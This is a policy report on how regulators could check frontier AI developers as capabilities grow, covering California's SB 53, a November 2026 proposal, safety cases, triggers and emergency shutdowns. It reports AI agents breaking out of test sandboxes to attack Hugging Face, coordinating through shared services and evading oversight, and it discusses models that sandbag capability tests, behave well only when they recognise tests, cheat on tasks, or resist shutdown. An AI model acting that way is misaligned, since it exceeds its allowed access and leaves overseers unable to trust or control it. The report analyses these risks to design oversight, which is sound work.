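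Requiring the measures that are ready would not be a big step, because SB 53 already makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights. A legislature could require that protection to include certain basic controls. The first three measures would have addressed much of what went wrong at OpenAI. But the rule would have to cover both the equipment and how staff respond to alerts, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the tests continue.

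The filter is harder to require by law, because the law would have to specify which models need one, and Anthropic's experience suggests that companies often can't tell exactly when a model becomes dangerous enough. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a filter unless the company shows that its model can't give meaningful help. Some harmless models would then need filters, and some honest biologists would have their work interrupted. That seems acceptable for the most capable general-purpose models but much harder to justify for small ones.

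Where technical safeguards aren't ready, reports are probably the best tool available. A company can explain what it knows about its model's aims, let outsiders challenge the explanation, and say how it would limit the damage if it were wrong. But if nobody knows how to make a particular use of a model safe, a regulator has to accept the risk or restrict that use, for example by keeping the model away from the systems that train its successor. SB 53 gives the state no clear power to impose such a restriction.

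### Can anyone trust a safeguard that nobody tests?

If a law required safeguards but no tests or reports, a company might install a filter that meets the rule on the day of release and never find out that it had stopped working. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards on all four widely used chatbots they tested. MeriTalk reports that they ran too few trials to compare the products.

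Filters can also get weaker even if the company changes nothing, because attackers learn from each other. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts on 1 January and its performance falls steadily to 50% by the end of December. It will stop an average of 70% over the year, so six of the twenty dangerous attempts will succeed. A regulator that relied on the January figure would have expected two. If someone tests the filter every three months and the company restores it to 90% each time, the average rises to 85% and three attempts succeed.

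Companies can do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the company's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to find weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past the filters. In October 2026, it reported meeting this goal almost three months early. If the result is right, Anthropic can now test its filters more often than with outsiders alone. But the company set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome, so a regulator would still want an independent team to attack the same filters.

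The regulator also has to be able to act on what the team finds. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. In the example of the weakening filter, the tests every three months prevent harm only because the company makes repairs after each one. If the testers find new weaknesses but nobody can make the company fix them, six attempts will still succeed.

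## How should reporting and checking change as AI systems become more capable?

Testing a filter every three months may be enough while the model behind it stays the same. But companies keep releasing more capable models, so a schedule that works now may be too slow next year.

One way to measure how quickly AI systems are improving is to track the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, in which models must succeed 80% of the time. METR, which developed the measure, calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

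If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. The table shows this growth factor for the intervals in current laws and proposals.

| Interval | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months: SB 53's review of safety frameworks | 8-fold | 17-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 months: summaries of internal use | 1.7-fold | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
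| 15 days: SB 53's incident deadline | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| 48 hours: California's proposed incident deadline | 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

At the middle rate, a company could write its framework for models that can do a day's work and not have to review it until models can do eight days' work.

These figures are uncertain, partly because the best models are now too capable for the tests. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Most of the tasks also involve software, so an eightfold increase doesn't mean a model is eight times better at helping someone grow a virus. The calculation is good evidence that a yearly review is too slow, but it can't determine how often each danger should be reviewed.

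The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for shorter incident deadlines than the pace of model improvement, since models improve so little in 15 days. OpenAI's agents crashed the company's software server between 4 and 6 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July. If the crash had counted as an incident, a report due within 15 days could have arrived after the attack, while one due within 48 hours would have arrived about three days before it. The shorter deadline would have helped only if someone who received the report could have stopped the tests from restarting.

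Legislatures act too slowly to meet any of these deadlines. The California Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53 once a year, according to the Governor of California (2025). If a change then takes two years to pass and come into force, a time horizon that doubles every four months will grow 64-fold in that time. A law therefore needs duties that become stricter without a new vote.

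The European Code already contains one such duty. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that adequate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one company finds a better way to catch disguised requests for a virus, its rivals may have to adopt something as good, even if the Code hasn't changed.

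### What should trigger heavier duties?

The American laws mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A company knows this number roughly before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long. But as developers learn to train models more efficiently, dangerous models can fall below the threshold. A company can also increase a model's capabilities without much more training compute, by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by giving a finished model more computing power to work through each problem. And a company that wants to avoid the law can plan a training run just below 10^26 operations. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests, but it is a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs.

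Measured capability is a more direct sign of danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, starts with cheap preliminary tests and adds fuller measures for models that cross set thresholds. A small company might give its model 200 questions about viruses and hire biologists only if the score is high. This keeps costs down, but a capable model could score too low to trigger the fuller measures if testers fail to draw out its full ability or if it deliberately does badly.

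*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study published by the European Commission's research centre, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines tests of capability with tests of safety. It is safer to impose heavier duties when a model is either highly capable or behaves badly in safety tests than to require both. If both were required, a capable model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them would avoid the heavier duties.

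Internal use is another possible trigger, since a model can cause harm before any customer has it. But companies can define internal use narrowly. The framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight. Rather than internal use, a company could also call its work testing or training, which is what OpenAI's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face. A better trigger would be the moment a model can run commands on a real computer, whatever the company calls the activity.

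Incidents can trigger duties that nobody thought of in advance. In September 2026, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) ordered a review of California's rules, citing agents that had defeated security protocols and several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. But a duty triggered by an incident applies only after something has gone wrong, and only if the company counts it as an incident. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki because they didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

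OpenAI's newer definition is much better. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development onwards. But the oldest of the first six cases OpenAI published under these rules dated from October 2025, 11 months before publication. At the four-month doubling rate, the time horizon would have grown almost sevenfold in that time.

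Since each trigger can miss a dangerous model, a regulator should act on whichever one goes off first, but this produces more false alarms than using a single trigger. If each of four independent triggers has a 10% chance of going off for a harmless model, there is a 34% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9^4). The first response should therefore be cheap, such as another round of tests. The regulator should require expensive safeguards only if the results are bad or the company fails to run the tests.

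### Can companies warn regulators in advance?

All these triggers go off when a model has already become more dangerous or soon will, but a regulator may need most of a year to hire a virologist. The European Code deals with this by requiring forecasts. A company that signs it must divide each severe risk into tiers and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions.

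Suppose a company forecasts a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within nine months and a 50% chance within 15 months. If the regulator needs nine months to hire and train reviewers, it should start now. If it waits until nine months before the 50% date, it will be unprepared in at least a fifth of cases. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, they will be able to do tasks almost five times as long by the time the new reviewers start.

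Companies may forecast later dates than they expect, to delay the heavier duties. A regulator can't tell from one missed date whether the company was dishonest or unlucky, but it can compare many forecasts with what happened. If a company gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of being reached by a certain date, it would reach six of them by then less than 1% of the time, assuming the forecasts were honest and the milestones independent. Milestones are usually related, since one good model may reach several at once, so the evidence would be weaker than that figure suggests. The regulator could also ask outside forecasters for their own dates.

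### What does California propose?

On 18 November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report whose recommendations go far beyond SB 53. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four experts. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to regulate technology at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.

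The table compares the report's recommendations, which have no legal force, with current law. Its sources are the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), CalMatters' list of the recommendations, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays reporting from Anadolu Agency. The incident deadlines come from Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

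| Mechanism | SB 53 | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Each large company writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency |
| Outside checks | None compulsory | Licensed organisations turn the standards into tests and assess models during training, development and deployment |
| What the state sees | Confidential summaries, incident reports and redacted public documents | The verifiers' unredacted findings as well |
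| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 48 hours for most incidents; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks; more kinds of incident |
| AI that develops AI | Summaries of risk from internal use | Companies also disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state can limit such work |
| Shutdown | No specific duty | Companies show they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
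| Whistleblowers | Certain current employees | Contractors and former employees too |

Access to unredacted findings may be the most useful change, since Illinois will get only a redacted copy of each audit. California's proposal would also protect the biologists in the earlier example if they worked as contractors.

CalMatters reports that the state could take away a verifier's licence for lacking independence or expertise. The report also recommends considering a system in which officials assign verifiers to companies, one of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat.

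The computing power disclosure addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If a company used 10% of its research computing power for experiments run by AI in one quarter and 40% two quarters later, officials would know to ask who checks the results. But a company could easily manipulate the number, for example by counting an experiment as human research because an employee clicked "approve" before it started. The regulator would need a sample of the experiments and records of how long people spent reviewing them. It could also compare the number with the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews.

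### How would an emergency shutdown work?

The company would act first. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would prepare shutdown procedures with the cloud providers whose computers they rent. The procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would test them regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

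The state would step in if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model before issuing an order. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

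The duty to use the least restrictive measure matters because a false alarm could be expensive. In an invented example, stopping a model completely for three days costs its users and developer $200 million, while disabling only its agents costs $20 million. If either would prevent a $10 billion catastrophe, the complete stop is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, and disabling the agents is worthwhile when it is above 0.2%. This suggests that "compelling evidence" may be too strict a standard for small, reversible measures. A regulator could be allowed to pause one test for a day on much weaker evidence than it needs to stop a product that millions of people use.

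A shutdown order also requires someone who can judge the evidence within hours. An official who doesn't learn how a company isolates its agents until there is an emergency will probably either do nothing or stop everything. Regular drills would help both companies and officials. The company would stage an escape, and the officials would decide what to order using only the information they would have in a real one.

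Al Bayan reports that California acknowledges one large gap, the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent outside servers. The state has to act before such models are released.

### Has California turned the proposal into law?

California had not done so by 2 December 2026. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He also said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). He didn't name the lawmakers, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

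The new legislature was due to meet on 7 December, so the decision will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January. Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Newsom planned an executive order to let agencies start preparing before the bills passed. That is useful because a law requiring licensed verifiers can't work until the state has decided what verifiers must know and found people who qualify.

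### What is a safety case for training?

Laws that apply only once a model is released can't prevent a disaster during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds.

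Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, like those Britain requires for oil platforms. OpenAI would apply this method before deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already raised that idea by including decisions about whether to develop a system. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and investigations of misbehaviour.

A safety case for a training run might make three claims:

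- The agents can't reach the internet or each other. As evidence, skilled attackers tried to get out of the same set-up and failed.
- If agents do get out, the run will stop before they cause serious harm. As evidence, the company staged escapes at different times of day and measured how long each response took.
- The model won't become much more capable than the one the attackers used. As evidence, the company predicted its progress and will test it at regular intervals.

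A reviewer could have challenged the first claim in May 2026 by asking which services OpenAI's sandboxes shared. These included Artifactory, where the agents left each other messages. The second claim would have failed in September, when a run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape.

The third claim makes training different from an oil platform, because training changes the model while the safety case is in force and could teach it to get around its safeguards. The argument should therefore expire, for example after 30 days or when the model's score on hacking tasks rises by a set amount, whichever comes first. The company would then have to show that the isolation still works against the more capable model.

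OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that companies can soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways as they improve. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow down releases.

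This is good evidence that at least one leading company considers the method practical. But OpenAI's own staff and board committee oversee the decisions, so the process has the same weakness as other safety cases that a company both writes and accepts. A regulator could improve on this without approving every restart of every run. It could read each safety case, send a skilled team to attack a few of them without warning, and stop a run if a central claim turned out to be false.

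### What would the federal bills add?

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan propose audits twice a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in the six months between audits. A company such as Anthropic could also release several models in that time. Audits every six months can show whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether each new model is safe.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A developer that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The department oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and staff who are legally allowed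 to know how weapons work.

These bills cover different failures. Testing before release could catch a weak virus filter. An audit could show that the company later loosened the filter without retesting it. Neither would reliably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. A federal law that combined both bills would still need OpenAI's check on training, or something like it.

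### How could duties grow with capability?

No government has yet adopted a complete scale, but the proposals fit together fairly well. The first level in the table below follows METR's template. The second builds on SB 53 and California's new proposal, and the third on the European Code and Anthropic's weapons thresholds. The last two build on OpenAI's safety cases and California's proposed limits on self-improvement.

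| Model's ability | What the company reports | How often | Who verifies it | What the regulator must be able to do | Compulsory safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited:** cheap tests find no dangerous ability | Test results | Once per model | The company; the regulator repeats a few tests at random | Run standard tests | Ordinary computer security |
| **Frontier:** among the most capable models, but no meaningful help with severe harm | Framework, risk report, internal use, incidents and near-misses | Framework every six months; internal use every three; incidents within 48 hours | An auditor checks compliance; the regulator reads every report | Demand records, repeat tests and pause a dangerous experiment | Isolated tests, records the model can't alter, and staff who can stop a test |
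| **Hazardous:** can help make known weapons or hack real systems without supervision | The above, plus the full risk report before release and results of attacks on the safeguards | Attack results every month | A licensed organisation tests each model and its filters before release | Attack the filters itself and order repairs or a withdrawal | Misuse filters, monitoring, strict limits on access to weights and a tested shutdown |
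| **Expert:** can replace scarce weapons experts or greatly speed up AI research | The above, plus safety cases for training and release, and computing power used for automated research | A new safety case at each stage and at least every month | Verifiers assigned by the state work inside the company; the regulator repeats some of their tests | Judge a safety case, study the model's internals and stop training or release | Automatic stops, the strongest practical protection of weights, and human review of changes to training systems |
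| **Self-improving:** can design its successor without human input | The above, plus plans for each successor | Before each successor | The verifiers and the regulator separately | Limit the work and detect violations | No new successor until the regulator accepts the safety case |

The intervals are judgements. At a doubling every four months, the time horizon grows by about 19% in a month, so a monthly safety case would cover a model fairly similar to the one the reviewers last saw. If progress slowed to a doubling every year, the same growth would take three months, so a regulator should be able to lengthen the interval without asking the legislature.

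A model's most dangerous ability should decide its level. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, which would make it hazardous even if it were poor at hacking. If a company can't show that a model belongs at a lower level, the duties of the higher level should apply. Otherwise the company could keep a model at a low level by testing it badly. But a model should move down if better evidence shows it is less dangerous than people thought.

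Some companies may already be near the expert level, judging by what Anthropic indicated in November about its threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. No American law requires the checks for that level, so the measures in the regulators column are as urgent as those in the company columns.

The law has to set rules for models at a level the regulator isn't ready to check. A company could release a frontier-level model before it is checked, but an expert-level model should be checked first, because a virus can't be recalled once it has begun to spread. Requiring the check first would let a government delay a release just by hiring too few reviewers. To reduce this problem, the law could set a fixed deadline, let the company turn to an outside verifier if officials miss it, and charge fees that pay for enough staff.

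### How much would it cost?

A full check would take 30 reviewer-weeks, according to the earlier estimate for the AI Office. If a reviewer-week costs $10,000, including equipment, four full checks a year would cost $1.2 million. That is 0.24% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the threshold for large developers in the state laws. The share would be far smaller for the leading companies.

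If a new model would raise that company's revenue by 20%, delaying its release by two weeks would cost about $3.8 million in lost sales, more than three times the cost of the four checks. That is a good reason to start checking during training, when reviewers can study earlier versions of the model and leave only the final tests for the end.

Continuous work at the expert level would take the most staff time. If four companies reached that level and each needed five full-time reviewers, the work would take 880 reviewer-weeks a year, which is all the review time the EU's safety unit was estimated to have. Officials would have to leave most of the work to licensed verifiers and use their own time to repeat tests. California's report also proposes a surcharge on verifiers' fees to pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, according to CalMatters. Officials could use the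 cluster to repeat tests if the state reserves some of its machines for this.

### Can regulators keep the extra information safe?

At higher levels, regulators hold more dangerous information. A collection of unredacted findings from every leading company would be valuable to spies, criminals and rivals because it would describe the weak points in each company's filters and security. It could also help a later, misaligned model if the documents were in its training data.

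Officials could read the most sensitive findings at the company and keep only their own conclusions and a cryptographic fingerprint of each document. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the code. If the regulator later investigates, it can demand the document and use the fingerprint to check whether the company has altered it.

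The public should still learn which level each model is on, which checks the company passed and how many incidents it reported. Without this information, outsiders couldn't tell if a regulator was lenient with one company. The share of computing power a company uses for automated research may be a trade secret, but a regulator could publish the average across all companies.

### Would this give governments too much power?

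An official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it for bad reasons, such as its developer's criticism of a governor. The struggle over the federal restrictions on Anthropic's models makes political interference a realistic worry. Becker's bill on the pace of development, or a limit on self-improvement, could also let officials decide which company gets ahead.

California's proposal includes some protections, such as court review of shutdown orders. A law could also make these orders expire automatically after a few days and require officials to publish their reasons, with dangerous details removed. Limits on self-improvement should apply to every company on the same level. These protections would make it harder to single out one company for punishment, though they can't remove that risk.

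If governments have no power to intervene, a few executives decide whether to build systems that could escape everyone's control. That also concentrates power, and the people affected can't vote the executives out. So the case for shutdown powers is strong for expert-level systems but much weaker for ordinary frontier models, where a mistaken shutdown order is more likely than a catastrophe.

### What about small and open developers?

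The governor's office wrote that California's proposed minimum standards would apply to all AI developers, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the state applied the same standards to everyone, a ten-person company could need a compliance department. Under the scale above, it would run a few cheap tests and take on heavier duties only if its model could do something dangerous. A small company with a hazardous model would still need a filter, because the virus would be just as deadly whatever the company's size.

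Developers of open models face a harder problem because they publish the weights, which anyone can download, study and change. Researchers and small businesses benefit, but users can remove the filters, and neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies. Reviewers should therefore test an open model with its safeguards removed and after people have tried to make it dangerous through extra training.

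A regulator could also require a safety margin, since users may find better ways to use the model for years after its release. For example, a developer might have to keep the weights private if the model came close to the hazardous level. Some useful models that would never have hurt anyone would then stay closed. That seems justified when the danger is an epidemic, but not when it is slightly better spam. Developers could still give vetted researchers access to a closed model, although this wouldn't help people who want to run it on their own computers.

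### Should there be one federal rule?

A company that must satisfy California, New York and Illinois may write similar reports in three formats and answer the same questions three times. A single federal regulator could hire one team of virologists, use classified information and cover developers in every state. These are large advantages at the upper levels, where experts are scarce and the threats include foreign governments.

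But a federal law could replace the state laws with weaker rules. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, California's experts argued that states could protect people while leaving room for federal action that offered "a comparable degree of protection", as Government Technology reported. Newsom has now asked Congress to adopt California's new proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

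A floor preserves the states' ability to respond first, but also some of the duplication. A state could also add a badly designed rule that affects the whole country, because companies offer the same models everywhere. A reasonable compromise would be a federal law that replaces a state duty only when the federal duty is at least as strict and the federal regulator has the staff and powers to enforce it. SB 53 already has a version of this for incidents, since the Office of Emergency Services can accept reports made under a federal rule that is equivalent or stricter. States could keep the right to receive the unredacted findings, so they could act if a president told the federal regulator not to.
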